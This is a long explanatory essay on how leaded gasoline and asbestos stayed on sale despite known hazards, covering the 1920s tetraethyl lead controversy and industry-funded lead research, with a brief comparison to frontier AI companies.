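# Leaded gasoline and asbestos: how manufacturers kept selling known hazards, and what carries over to frontier AI

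## The two products and how they cause harm

Leaded gasoline is motor fuel that contains a little tetraethyl lead, a compound that lets car engines run at higher pressure. Asbestos is a group of minerals that split into fine, strong, heat-resistant fibres. Companies sold both through most of the twentieth century, and both caused disease on a scale that researchers took decades to measure. Leaded gasoline went on sale in the United States in February 1923, according to *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005), a history of the additive. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) reports that Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars in 2021. Asbestos is still on sale. *Asbestos* (Flanagan, 2026), a yearly summary from the US Geological Survey, estimates that the world used about 930,000 tonnes of it in 2025.

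### What tetraethyl lead does in an engine

A gasoline engine draws fuel and air into a cylinder, squeezes the mixture with a piston and lights it with a spark. Squeezing the mixture harder gets more power out of the same fuel but also heats it more. Past a certain point, some of the fuel burns before the flame from the spark reaches it. This is called engine knock, and it limits how much an engine can compress the mixture.

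The early burning is a chain reaction in which fragments of broken fuel molecules break up other molecules. Tetraethyl lead is a lead atom attached to four small hydrocarbon groups, which let the lead dissolve in gasoline. In the heat of the cylinder, the weak bonds between the lead and these groups break. The freed lead and lead oxide capture the fuel fragments, which stops the chain reaction and keeps the fuel from burning before the spark. About one part in 1,300 by weight is enough. Researchers at General Motors found the effect in December 1921, and Kovarik notes that a penny's worth treated a gallon.

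Lead left in the engine would soon have fouled it, so the makers added two more compounds, one containing chlorine and one containing bromine, which turn the lead into salts that evaporate and leave with the exhaust. The additive therefore worked as intended only when most of the lead went out of the tailpipe and into the street.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced its first limits on lead in all grades of gasoline in November 1973. EPA (1973) estimated that well over 200,000 tons of lead were going into American gasoline each year. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), the two officials who drafted the limits, write in their memoir, *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, that most of the lead from car exhaust was emitted in cities. When leaded gasoline use peaked worldwide in the 1970s and 1980s, virtually every country added lead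 to its motor fuel.

### How lead injures

Concentrated tetraethyl lead causes acute harm, meaning injury that appears within hours or days of exposure and is easy to link to its cause. Workers who breathed its vapour had convulsions, snatched at hallucinated insects and became violent. Some died within the week, as happened at a New Jersey refinery in October 1924.

Drivers and pedestrians were exposed to lead from exhaust, not to the compound in that form. The lead settled as dust on streets, in soil and inside houses, and small children took it in by swallowing dirt and dust. Angrand and colleagues list lower intelligence, shorter attention spans, dyslexia and failure at school as effects in children, and high blood pressure, kidney disease, heart disease and stroke as effects in adults. Researchers know of no safe level of lead.

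Both products cause slow-acting harm, meaning injury that appears after years or builds up in steps too small to notice in one person. A child who has lost a few IQ points to lead looks like any other child, and a doctor examining the child can't tell what the score would have been without the lead. The loss shows up only when someone measures lead in many children and compares their IQ scores.

The blood lead level, the usual measure for such comparisons, is the number of micrograms (millionths of a gram) of lead in a decilitre of blood, and it mainly reflects recent exposure. In the 1950s and 1960s doctors associated lead poisoning with levels of about 60 to 80 or higher, at which they saw anaemia, stomach pain and brain damage. When EPA first proposed health limits in 1972, it worried about levels above 40, at which lead interferes with the body's production of heme, the part of the blood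 that carries oxygen. By 2009 the official level of concern for children was 10. Bridbord and Hanson point out that nobody could have identified the effects of the lower levels much earlier, because almost every American child was above 10 and there was no unexposed group to compare them with.

In the late 1970s, nearly 80% of American children aged one to five had a blood lead level of 10 micrograms per deciliter or more. By the early 1990s, fewer than 5% did. Gasoline doesn't account for the whole fall, since lead was also being removed from house paint and plumbing over the same years. In Christchurch, New Zealand, blood lead fell markedly between 1978 and 1984 while the lead in gasoline did not change. Still, an earlier review of 17 studies from five continents, which Angrand and colleagues set out to update, found a median correlation of 0.94 between lead in gasoline and lead in blood.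 Any two falling trends will correlate, so the figure for a single city proves little, but the same pattern in so many places is much better evidence that leaded gasoline raised blood lead.

### What asbestos was for and what the fibres do

Builders and manufacturers wanted asbestos because it resists heat and chemicals and has high tensile strength. They used it in pipe insulation, brake linings, gaskets, roofing sheets and cement water pipes. American consumption peaked at 803,000 tonnes in 1973, according to Flanagan. *Global Asbestos Disaster* (Furuya, Chimed-Ochir and colleagues, 2018) puts the world peak at 4.73 million tonnes in 1980. By 2010, cement products made up more than 85% of the remaining demand.

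The fibres do their damage when people inhale them, and people inhale them whenever somebody mines, cuts, sprays or tears out the material. Three diseases account for nearly all the deaths:

- Asbestosis is scarring of the lungs. It gets worse over time and has no cure.
- Lung cancer from asbestos looks like lung cancer from other causes, smoking above all.
- Mesothelioma is a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, and asbestos causes most cases of it.

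Furuya and colleagues estimate that asbestos kills about 255,000 people a year. Asbestosis accounts for about 3,500 of these deaths and mesothelioma for 30,000 to 38,000. Most of the rest are from lung cancer, and this is the less certain part of the estimate. Doctors seldom record asbestos as the cause of a lung cancer, and showing that it was the cause in one patient would require counting the fibres in the lungs after death. Researchers therefore use mesothelioma deaths to gauge how much asbestos a population breathed, and estimate lung cancer deaths from that. Older estimates from the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization (ILO) were less than half as high, at 107,000 to 112,000.

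The same paper gives a rule of thumb of one death for every 20 tonnes of asbestos used. Dividing the 4.73 million tonnes used in 1980 by the 255,000 deaths in 2016 gives between 18 and 19 tonnes per death. This is crude, because the people who died in 2016 had breathed fibres over many different years, but it gives the order of magnitude.

The 36-year gap in that sum accounts for latency, the time between first exposure and the appearance of disease. Furuya and colleagues put the latency for asbestos at 30 to 50 years. An insulation worker who first handled the material at 20 might fall ill at 60, perhaps long after leaving the trade. Deaths therefore continue after use has stopped. *The Case for a Global Ban on Asbestos* (LaDou, Castleman and colleagues, 2010) includes a projection of about 90,000 mesothelioma deaths in Great Britain by 2050, 65,000 of them after 2001.

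Lead and asbestos both cause harm slowly, but the harm from asbestos is easier to trace. A doctor who sees mesothelioma has a strong reason to ask about asbestos, even forty years after exposure, whereas a teacher has no particular reason to connect a child's restlessness to gasoline.

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, makes up about 95% of all the asbestos used since 1900, and it is the only type still in large-scale use. Its producers have long argued that workers can handle it safely and that the danger lies in the other types, chiefly blue asbestos (crocidolite) and brown (amosite). LaDou and colleagues reject this. They are campaigners as well as scientists, and four of them later went to court to argue that the American ban on chrysotile was too narrow. But EPA agrees with them on the main point. It concluded in 2024 that chrysotile can cause lung cancer, mesothelioma and asbestosis, along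 with cancers of the larynx and ovary. The records of past exposure are too poor to settle well whether chrysotile is less potent, fibre for fibre, than the blue and brown types.

### Warnings, proof and who had to supply it

Much of the disagreement about how to judge the lead industry comes from failing to distinguish warnings of harm from proof of it. A warning gives reasons to expect harm, while proof requires that somebody has measured the harm and traced it to its cause.

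In April 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning from gasoline would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public or the government noticed. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (Mielke, 2018) quotes the speech and shows that the prediction held up well. But Henderson had no measurements of harm in the general public, and according to Mielke, no instrument before the 1940s could measure lead in the small quantities that mattered. *Lead Poisoning* (Lewis, 1985), an official history, states that scientists had only very recently become able to prove that lead from car exhaust harms health at low levels. If so, EPA set its limits in 1973 before the proof was complete.

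Bridbord and Hanson point out that the lead industry was the main supporter of research on the health effects of lead, so the absence of proof was partly the industry's own doing. Proof may have been lacking and the industry may have been partly responsible for that, but it is hard to judge how much weight each point deserves.

When proof is missing, the outcome depends on whether the maker must show that a product is safe or critics must show that it is harmful. Robert Kehoe, medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive, put this burden of proof on the critics. He accepted only hard facts about the results of exposure, not conjecture about future harm, a position that *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) traces to 1925. EPA shifted part of the burden in 1972, when it read the Clean Air Act as allowing precautions without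 irrefutable evidence of harm.

### The main dates

The date leaded gasoline left the American market depends on what one counts. Kovarik says it was gone by 1986, but that was the year the permitted amount of lead fell to a tenth of a gram per gallon. EPA dates the final step of the phase-out to January 1996. The legal position on asbestos became clearer only on 19 November 2026, when a federal appeals court dismissed every challenge to the 2024 chrysotile ban, from both industry and health groups. In the opinion, *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, Engelhardt (2026) wrote that the challengers lacked standing because none had properly shown an injury that would entitle it to sue. The court did not rule on whether the ban itself was sound. The same court had struck down an earlier ban in 1991, as Gelman points out in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (2026).

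| Stage | Product | Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | Leaded gasoline | 1922 | Scientists write to General Motors about the danger | Kovarik |
| First warning | Asbestos | Before 1938 | Asbestosis is already a well-recognized disease by this year | Furuya and colleagues |
| Official finding | Leaded gasoline | 1926 | A panel for the US Surgeon General sees "no good grounds" for a ban | Lewis |
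| Official finding | Leaded gasoline | 1973 | EPA concludes that lead from exhaust endangers public health | Bridbord and Hanson |
| Official finding | Asbestos | 1938 | An ILO encyclopedia connects asbestos with cancer, a first for the organization | Furuya and colleagues |
| Binding US limit | Leaded gasoline | 1973 | EPA issues the first federal health limits, which take effect in 1976 after a court fight | Bridbord and Hanson |
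| US ban | Asbestos | 1989 | EPA issues a ban, on top of existing workplace limits; a court strikes it down in 1991 | Gelman |
| US ban | Asbestos | 2024 | EPA bans the remaining uses of chrysotile, with long deadlines for some | Gelman |
| End of use | Leaded gasoline | 1996 | Final step of the US phase-out for road fuel | EPA |
| End of use | Leaded gasoline | 2021 | Algeria stops; small piston aircraft and some racing cars still use leaded fuel | Angrand and colleagues |
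| End of use | Asbestos | 2037 | Deadline for the last permitted US use; no end date worldwide | Flanagan |

### Three mechanisms that kept the products on sale

Sponsored research is research funded by a party with a financial interest in the result. It can be accurate, but the problem with lead was that little other research was available for decades, and most of the relevant studies published before the early 1970s favoured the industry.

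Agenda control is power over which questions researchers study, what access and methods they have, and what they publish. Paying for research often brings this power, but it's possible to have one without the other. When the US Bureau of Mines, a government body, tested leaded exhaust on animals in the 1920s, its contract gave General Motors control over the results and when they were released.

Regulatory delay is the time between credible evidence of a hazard and a binding rule that limits it. If the letters of 1922 count as credible evidence, the delay for leaded gasoline was 54 years, ending when the federal limits took effect. Counted from EPA's own finding of danger in 1973, it was three years, most of them spent in court. Any estimate of the delay therefore depends on a judgement about when a warning became strong enough to act on.

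Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. People compare these companies with the makers of lead additives and asbestos because AI companies also do or fund much of the research on the dangers of their own products and control how closely outsiders can examine them, while governments are still working out binding rules. The comparison is imperfect because some of the harms people fear from AI would be sudden, whereas lead and asbestos did most of their damage slowly.

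## Leaded gasoline goes on sale despite warnings, 1921–1926

General Motors researchers spent about five years looking for a way to stop engine knock before they tried tetraethyl lead. Charles Kettering, the company's head of research, described the search at a federal conference in May 1925, and the US Public Health Service (1925) published the verbatim record as *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question*. Iodine worked at about 3% of the fuel, and aniline, a chemical used in dyes, at about 2%, but nobody could supply enough of either. The team then went through the elements by atomic weight, noticed that heavy ones tended to work best, and tried lead almost as a last resort. By Kettering's account, the lead compound was forty or fifty times as effective as anything they had tried.

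Sales began in Dayton, Ohio, on 1 February 1923, through small hand pumps that an oil company attached to its ordinary gasoline pumps. A month later Thomas Midgley, who ran the fuel work under Kettering, estimated in a letter that Kovarik cites that the product could earn about $36 million a year, assuming a fifth of the gasoline market at 3 cents a gallon. By October 1924 about 17,000 of the hand pumps were in use.

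General Motors received warnings well before the first sale. Scientists at MIT, Harvard and Yale wrote to Midgley and Kettering, as did Charles Kraus, a chemist who had worked on tetraethyl lead for years. Kraus called it "a creeping and malicious poison" and said it had killed a member of his dissertation committee.

Another warning came in October 1922, when William Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, wrote to the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang in the air near the ground on busy streets. Rosner and Markowitz trace the response in *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985). An assistant surgeon general wanted experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year, and that ordinary use of the fuel would show whether it put people at risk. He advised getting the data from industry. So in December the Surgeon General, Hugh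 Cumming, who headed the service, wrote to DuPont, the chemical company that was to make the compound and owned part of General Motors. Midgley replied that the companies had considered the matter very seriously, but that "no actual experimental data has been taken". He was still confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

### The Bureau of Mines contract

General Motors did look for outside scientists. Yandell Henderson, the Yale physiologist, told the 1925 conference that the company had asked him in 1922 to investigate the compound. He had refused the terms, because he wanted more freedom than the subordinate role on offer. The company turned instead to the US Bureau of Mines, which had laboratories in Pittsburgh. Rosner and Markowitz reconstruct from the correspondence how the terms tightened over the following year:

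1. Under the first agreement, of September 1923, General Motors paid for the work and the bureau supplied the laboratories and the government's name. Kettering asked the bureau not to issue its usual progress reports, because newspapers were apt to print "scare headlines". The bureau remained fairly free to publish its final conclusions.
2. Bureau staff stopped using the word "lead" in their letters to each other and wrote "ethyl", the trade name. When the bureau's chief chemist objected, the superintendent in Pittsburgh explained that letters sometimes leaked to the press, and that a leak would do less damage without that word in it.
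3. In June 1924 General Motors added a clause requiring the bureau to send it every manuscript before publication for "comment and criticism".
4. Two months later the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey had just set up, asked for "comment, criticism, and approval". The bureau agreed, which gave the company a veto over government research.

General Motors itself broke the silence in July 1924, five months before the bureau published its first full report, when a company research director wrote to the American Medical Association that the results would show no danger from exhaust, even after prolonged exposure.

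In the experiments, R. R. Sayers and his colleagues at the bureau exposed monkeys, dogs, rabbits, guinea pigs and pigeons in a chamber to diluted exhaust from an engine burning leaded gasoline. They did this 188 times over about eight months, for three or six hours at a time. The animals grew normally and showed no symptoms, and chemists found no lead stored in their bodies.

Critics said the chamber did not match real conditions. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, one of the country's top authorities on industrial lead poisoning, pointed out that the bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up. Henderson objected that the chamber air contained too little lead. Sayers had matched its lead level to that of air in which exhaust had raised carbon monoxide to 4 parts in 10,000. Henderson said carbon monoxide in garages reached 10 or 12 parts in 10,000 or more, so mechanics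 would breathe about three times as much lead as the animals had.

This objection was good for garages but weaker for streets. By Henderson's own figures, the air in New York's streets contained only a little over 1 part of carbon monoxide in 10,000, so the animals had breathed worse air than pedestrians did. But they had breathed it for only eight months, and lead accumulates in the body over years.

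In a second, more worrying series of tests, Sayers used gasoline with five times the normal dose of lead and left the chamber floor uncleaned for six months, after which the dust on it was 10.5% lead. Some animals of every species in the six-hour group stored lead, though none became visibly ill. David Edsall, dean of Harvard's School of Public Health, thought the extra lead roughly made up for the excessive dilution, and that this series was the best available guide to conditions in a garage.

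Sayers presented these results publicly in May 1925, while the company was still cooperating in the work. This is evidence against the view that Ethyl used its veto to suppress whatever it disliked. The contract still did harm, because outsiders could not tell which findings the company had influenced. Hamilton warned the Surgeon General that organised labour would never trust a negative result that General Motors had paid for.

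### The deaths at Bayway

In late October 1924 workers at Standard Oil's new tetraethyl lead plant at Bayway, New Jersey, began to go violently insane, and five died within a week. Workers had to open the reactor vessels between stages and recover parts by squeezing half-molten lead through grates with shovels and boots, so they breathed concentrated vapour all day. DuPont engineers had visited in September and judged the safety precautions "grossly inadequate". The workers called the product "loony gas" and held mock funerals for men who volunteered for the plant's better-paid jobs. One of the injured, Joseph Leslie, spent the next 40 years in a psychiatric hospital while most of his family believed he was dead.

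Accounts of the toll differ, mostly because they count different plants over different periods. Rosner and Markowitz report that of 49 men at Bayway, five died and 35 others had severe symptoms. Kovarik's 2005 history gives seven deaths at Bayway in one passage and five in another. Five is almost certainly right, and seven is also his figure for earlier deaths at the other two plants, General Motors' in Dayton and DuPont's at Deepwater, New Jersey.

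Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour organisation that investigated industrial disease, told the 1925 conference that 11 men had died and 149 had been poisoned across the three plants. Her organisation listed two deaths at Dayton and four at DuPont's Deepwater plant, which with the five at Bayway make 11. *The Ethyl conflict & the media* (Kovarik, 1994) gives a higher total of at least 17, which is consistent with five deaths at Bayway, two at Dayton and the ten at DuPont listed in Kovarik's later history. The difference is therefore in the DuPont deaths, and DuPont was the company best placed to hide them. The editor of a local newspaper told the *New York Times* that DuPont suppressed news from the plant, and the *Times* found more than 300 cases of poisoning there over two years.

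Company officials blamed the dead and injured. A Bayway supervisor said the men "probably went insane because they worked too hard". At a press conference on 30 October, Midgley blamed the injuries on workers ignoring instructions. He then washed his hands in a liquid he presented as tetraethyl lead and sniffed it for about a minute. Kovarik suspects the liquid was harmless glycerine, but this is a guess. A year earlier, Midgley had taken a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning.

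The county prosecutor believed that many of the men had not known the danger and that some had worked without masks or rubber gloves. New Jersey's labour commissioner said nobody had told him the plant was hazardous. A grand jury investigation ended in February 1925 without charges. The companies had some basis for talking about discipline, since careful handling and better equipment later reduced poisonings. But the rules they described penalized workers for lapses. At one plant, a man who did not bathe lost his day's pay, and Midgley told a newspaper that he fired anyone who spilled the compound on himself.

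At General Motors' urging, the Bureau of Mines released its favourable preliminary findings on 31 October, the day after the fifth man died. The findings did little to calm officials. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded gasoline, and New York City's ban lasted more than three years. New York State's health commissioner told the conference that the state had forbidden only the concentrated fluid and still allowed the diluted fuel under restrictions, although Rosner and Markowitz list the state among the places with bans. Ohio, where sales had begun, did nothing to stop them.

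The first public alarm contained an error. Henderson told reporters that a car with a faulty tank could cause "gas poisoning and mania" along Fifth Avenue. He was relying on General Motors, which had told him in 1922 that it planned to carry the undiluted compound in a second tank. He corrected himself within days and from then on warned of slow poisoning by dust.

### A consultant on both sides

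Emery Hayhurst, an industrial hygienist at Ohio's health department, had a reputation for independence. He advised the Workers' Health Bureau, which opposed leaded gasoline. The public did not know that he was also a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation.

According to Rosner and Markowitz, Hayhurst had made up his mind before the Bureau of Mines reported, and he suggested that its report say the finished fuel had none of the poisonous properties of its ingredients. The Workers' Health Bureau wrote criticisms of the report but chose not to send them to the government, so Hayhurst secretly passed copies to Sayers to help officials prepare replies. He also wrote an editorial for the *American Journal of Public Health*, whose editorial committee he sat on, saying that reports from around the country supported the claim of "complete safety". It ran unsigned, so readers could take it for the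 considered view of their profession.

Hayhurst's private letters suggest that he sincerely believed in the product, though he knew the arguments against it. He told Sayers that he could agree with a colleague who thought lead had no business in the human body, but feared that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions". His belief in the product doesn't excuse hiding the consultancy, because he was useful to Ethyl precisely because people thought he had no stake.

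### The conference of 20 May 1925

By early May, criticism of the Bureau of Mines tests had grown so strong that the Public Health Service was considering an independent study, the New York newspaper The World reported. Cumming called a conference for 20 May. Ethyl suspended sales on 5 May, after about 300 million gallons had been sold. Rosner and Markowitz place the suspension at the end of the conference, but both official bulletins date it to 5 May.

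Cumming opened by admitting that no federal law gave him power over the product, whatever the conference found. Henderson replied that the government would have full authority over gasoline if it were a food, and urged the delegates to ask Congress for a similar law covering other substances.

The companies defended the additive with three arguments. Kettering said that it would save oil, because higher compression could let engines get at least 50% more work from a gallon. American consumption was then rising from 12 billion gallons a year toward 15 billion. DuPont's manager said that the factories were now safe. Frank Howard of Standard Oil, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and said that the companies could not abandon it out of fear, only on proof.

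The evidence that the fuel was safe in use came mostly from people who had handled it. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, had surveyed 170 men in Detroit who had been on the job for an average of 11 months. Most had spilled the fuel or the concentrated fluid on themselves, and none had an illness that he could trace to it. Hayhurst had written to health officers in 13 Ohio cities, and none of the 11 who replied knew of any harm. He argued that if the fuel was dangerous, more than two years of sales should have produced some cases.

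Robert Kehoe, who was studying the hazard for the companies, reported on 30 men in Dayton exposed to the fuel, most of them for two years. He found no signs of poisoning, but when he analysed urine and faeces from ten of them and from ten men with no known exposure, he found lead in both groups. Edsall thought the analysis must have gone wrong. A Yale colleague of Henderson's suggested that leaded gasoline had already contaminated everyone in the city. In Kehoe's animal experiment, the untreated guinea pigs contained as much lead as the treated ones, because he had moved them to a room where someone had stored old tetraethyl lead cans, and dust from the cans had reached their food. Henderson said health experts expected exactly this wherever people kept lead.

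Henderson did not accept the surveys that found no poisoning as evidence either, because he doubted that one ordinary physician in a thousand would recognise mild poisoning from inhaled lead. Edsall added that lead usually caused vague ill health, such as anaemia and stomach trouble, in far more people than it visibly poisoned, so he gave no weight to statements that nobody had been sick. He concluded that there was clearly a hazard, but that only a long and careful study of many people could measure its size.

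Hamilton objected that nobody could supervise the whole country the way an employer could supervise a factory, and said she knew of no lead trade that had become entirely safe even under supervision. She asked the chemists to find a substitute, citing Britain's experience during the war. Britain was desperate for fighter planes in 1916, but after 12 workers died from a solvent in the wing varnish, its chemists found a replacement within about a year.

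In the April speech that Mielke quotes, Henderson had warned that lead poisoning would "come on so insidiously" that leaded fuel would be almost universal before anyone noticed. If he was right, evidence of harm would appear late, and the conference could conclude very little from the absence of cases after two years.

A first draft of the delegates' resolution called for sales to stop until a committee had reported. Howard objected "most strenuously" to the conference taking such action, and an Ethyl officer complained that the draft would force the company to do what it was already doing by choice. The delegates compromised on a text that endorsed Ethyl's decision to suspend sales temporarily. It asked the Surgeon General to appoint seven experts, to pay for their work entirely from public funds, and to report the results to another public conference with labour represented.

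### Was there an alternative?

Midgley had told chemists in April 1925 that, so far as science knew, tetraethyl lead was the only material that could do the job. The companies' own statements at the conference showed that this was untrue. Kettering explained that his laboratory measured knock against a standard fuel containing 40% benzene, and that alcohols also allowed high compression. Howard said that benzene blends had made up 70% of the gasoline sold in Baltimore in 1923.

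Kovarik (1994), in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, argues from the private record that General Motors chose lead over other workable options. Midgley wrote in a 1922 paper that engineers had known for some time that alcohol and benzene reduced knock, and in an internal memo he called alcohol the fuel of the future. In September 1925 Howard wrote to Kettering that benzene blends were "equal or superior" to Standard's leaded gasoline at resisting knock. According to a 1936 DuPont history, one original motive for the lead research was to prepare engines for a switch to alcohol once oil ran short.

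A weaker version of the companies' claim is easier to defend. Kettering expected Americans to burn 12 billion gallons of fuel in 1925, and a 40% benzene blend would have required nearly 5 billion gallons of benzene. Alcohol worked at 10 to 20%, which would still have meant 1.2 to 2.4 billion gallons. A penny's worth of tetraethyl lead had the same effect on a gallon of fuel. Benzene was also poisonous, as Howard pointed out, and most of the guinea pigs that Sayers exposed to high concentrations of its vapour died. Alcohol was safer, and the US Commerce Department had just reported that about two dozen other industrial countries used it in fuel. Ford's staff told a member of the Surgeon General's committee that alcohol reportedly cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to make. At that price, a gallon of 10% blend would have contained one or two cents' worth of alcohol, which suggests that supply was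 a bigger obstacle than cost.

Nobody compared the options in public. The *World* reported that the conference was originally meant to last several days and hear claims for other additives, but that it decided at the last minute that these claims were outside its scope. Kovarik suspects that the question of other additives threatened the companies. The short meeting also has an innocent explanation. Henderson himself asked to finish that evening because he and his colleagues had come at their own expense and had work waiting.

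### The study of 252 men

Cumming's seven experts included Edsall, Reid Hunt of Harvard, who had warned General Motors in 1922, and the Yale public health professor C.-E. A. Winslow. They had to report by January if possible, so they designed a study that they could finish in about seven months. Investigators examined 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati and at two industrial plants:

| Group | Fuel or exposure | Men |
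|---|---|---|
| City drivers (comparison) | Unleaded gasoline | 36 |
| Drivers | Leaded gasoline, over about two years | 77 |
| Garage and filling-station workers (comparison) | Unleaded gasoline | 21 |
| Garage and filling-station workers | Leaded gasoline | 57 |
| Factory workers | Heavy lead dust | 61 |

The investigators found some stippling of red blood cells, an early sign of lead's effect, and slight storage of lead, but no clear case of poisoning from the fuel. They also questioned each man in confidence about rumours of injury. They acknowledged, in text issued with *Regulations Proposed Following the Tetra-Ethyl Lead Investigation*, that men who felt ill might already have left these jobs and so been missed by the examinations.

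The study also included only 134 men who drove vehicles fueled with leaded gasoline or worked with it. If the gasoline had poisoned one in every hundred such men, the study would have had about a one-in-four chance of finding no cases. All the subjects were working men, so the study could not have detected an effect on children.

The committee relied on a calculation to estimate the general public's exposure. Ethyl's laboratory had run a test engine for 1,000 hours and could not account for 70% of the lead in the exhaust, so it concluded that this lead had stayed in the engine. It attributed half of the remainder to the crankcase oil, leaving 15% to reach the air. Hunt used these figures to make what he called a "very tentative" estimate of about 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air.

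The assumption should have looked wrong at the time. Lead could not keep building up in an engine for the life of a car, and Kettering had told the conference in May that the company added bromine so that the lead would pass out of the motor. Still, replacing 15% with 100% would have raised Hunt's estimate only about sevenfold, which doesn't by itself explain why measurements in the 1960s were far higher. Hunt also had no air samples from real streets, and many more cars were burning leaded fuel by the 1960s.

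On 17 January 1926 the committee reported, in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926), that there were "at present no good grounds" for prohibiting the fuel, provided that the states regulated it properly. The committee warned that it might be wrong, because it had studied few people for a short time, widespread use might create conditions unlike those it had seen, and even slight storage of lead might in time cause chronic disease in susceptible people. It wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and asked for money from Congress to continue it under the Surgeon General.

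The Public Health Service then drafted rules for the states to adopt. Factories were to test workers' blood weekly at first and report poisonings every month. Manufacturers were to dye the fluid so that people would not use the gasoline for cleaning. The four sets of rules covered manufacture, mixing, distribution, and garages and filling stations, but not exhaust in the streets.

### Whether the clearance was defensible

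The committee's narrow finding was defensible, because nobody had shown that diluted leaded gasoline had poisoned anyone, despite two years of sales and much publicity that would have encouraged people to come forward. The members were not company men, and at least two had earlier voiced serious doubts. They were also more candid about the limits of their evidence than most of the people who later cited them.

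National sales are much harder to defend based on that finding. Edsall had said in May that only a very large and prolonged study could show how serious the hazard was. By January he had signed a report that was based on 252 men and did not resolve his objection.

The decision depended on who bore the burden of proof. Most health officials at the conference wanted strong evidence of harm before they would ban a useful product, which left the committee little choice but to clear leaded gasoline. Henderson wanted the maker to prove such a substance harmless before general use, and by that standard the committee could not have cleared the fuel. His standard was stricter than the precautionary one that a federal appeals court accepted for leaded gasoline in 1976.

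The delegates had discussed a middle course. Francis Patterson, the head of industrial hygiene for Pennsylvania, argued that a committee could learn nothing about drivers and garage men if nobody was selling the fuel. Henderson and Haven Emerson of Columbia University answered that investigators could supply it to many test garages and keep it off general sale. That would have taken years and cost the companies a great deal, but it would have produced evidence while the decision was still easy to reverse. Kettering had explained that the fuel had to be widely available before carmakers could redesign their engines around it, so each year of general sale would put more cars that needed it on the road.

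The handling of the committee's condition was indefensible. The committee had cleared the fuel for the time being, on the understanding that public research would continue. But the clearance had no expiry date, and the Surgeon General had neither the money nor the legal power to enforce the condition. The government did not carry out the studies. Kehoe, by then working for Ethyl, wrote that they should continue "at the expense of the industry most concerned", and he ran them himself for decades.

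## The lead industry runs the research on lead, 1926–1965

Robert Kehoe was 30 and earning $110 a month as a physiology instructor at the University of Cincinnati when General Motors hired him in May 1924 to investigate the poisonings at its Dayton plant. Within a year he was medical director of the Ethyl Corporation and a consultant to DuPont. In 1930 he also became director of the university's new Kettering Laboratory, and later a professor of industrial medicine. The university paid him $1 a year, according to Nriagu, and the lead industry paid the rest of his salary. So the same man advised the company that sold the additive, ran the laboratory that tested it and testified about it as an academic. He kept the Ethyl post until 1958, according to a history of leaded gasoline published in The Nation in 2000.

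Ethyl, DuPont and Frigidaire (General Motors' refrigerator company) gave the university $130,000 to build and equip the laboratory. *The House That Robert A. Kehoe Built* (Campbell, 1966), an admiring account by a staff member, describes the laboratory's growth from 11 people to nearly 150, with more than 100 companies and government agencies as sponsors. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) states that industry supplied virtually all the money for lead research over the next 50 years, and that most of it went to Kehoe. A US Public Health Service official called it extremely unusual in medicine for one small group to do all the research on a subject.

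Kehoe defended this arrangement in *Statement Concerning the Hygienic Aspects of Lead in the Human Environment* (1966). He pointed out that few university or government laboratories could do such work in the 1920s. He also thought that a manufacturer should pay to test its own product, because the cost then falls on the people who buy it. Both points are reasonable, but the 1925 conference had asked for publicly funded research, and a company can pay for tests without employing the person who runs them.

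It is less clear who could approve the results. According to Campbell, the staff published at their own discretion, and the university's contracts protected its academic rights. William Ashe, a colleague whose tribute appeared alongside Campbell's, wrote that Kehoe insisted on publishing any serious hazard to workers or users, and nearly always won the resulting arguments with company lawyers. Howard (2011) writes in *The Polluters*, a review of a history of industrial pollution, that sponsors were promised they could review publications. These accounts are compatible, because sponsors could have reviewed papers without being able to block them.

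Campbell also compares the laboratory's relationship with a sponsor to a doctor's relationship with a patient, which suggests a good deal of confidentiality. By July 1965 the staff had produced 635 publications and about 700 reports to sponsors. Kehoe's reference list includes a clinical survey from 1955–56. A decade later, only its lead measurements had been published, by the Public Health Service in 1965.

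### Kehoe's four claims

Kovarik sums up Kehoe's position as four claims:

1. Lead in the body is natural.
2. The body has ways of coping with it, chiefly by excreting about as much as it absorbs.
3. Below a certain threshold, lead is harmless.
4. The public's exposure is far below that threshold.

The first claim was very useful to the industry. If people had always carried lead in their bodies, finding it in a driver's blood did not prove that it came from gasoline.

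Kehoe based the second claim on measurements showing that an average American adult swallowed about 0.3 milligrams of lead a day in food and drink and, over months, excreted roughly the same amount. He accepted that a little lead probably built up with age, mostly in the skeleton, but thought it was too little to matter.

Kehoe often stressed that people took in far more lead from food than from air, which was misleading by his own figures. The gut absorbs less than 10% of the lead that reaches it, whereas the lungs absorb up to half. He calculated that an adult absorbed about 0.03 milligrams a day from food and 0.02 to 0.03 from air, so breathing accounted for 40 to 50% of the total. He pointed out that coal smoke and burning waste also put lead into the air, but he could not say how much came from each source.

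The idea of a balance between lead intake and output may predate the research. Frank Howard of Standard Oil recalled in an oral history that Midgley had argued "from the outset" that everybody was exposed to lead and that only this balance mattered. Howard said that at the time this seemed to the companies to settle the problem.

### Feeding lead to volunteers

In 1937 Kehoe began giving people measured doses of lead. He first recorded how much lead each subject normally took in, by analysing duplicate portions of every meal, and how much they excreted in urine and faeces. Then he gave them lead dissolved in water, a third of the daily dose with each meal, for several months to more than four years.

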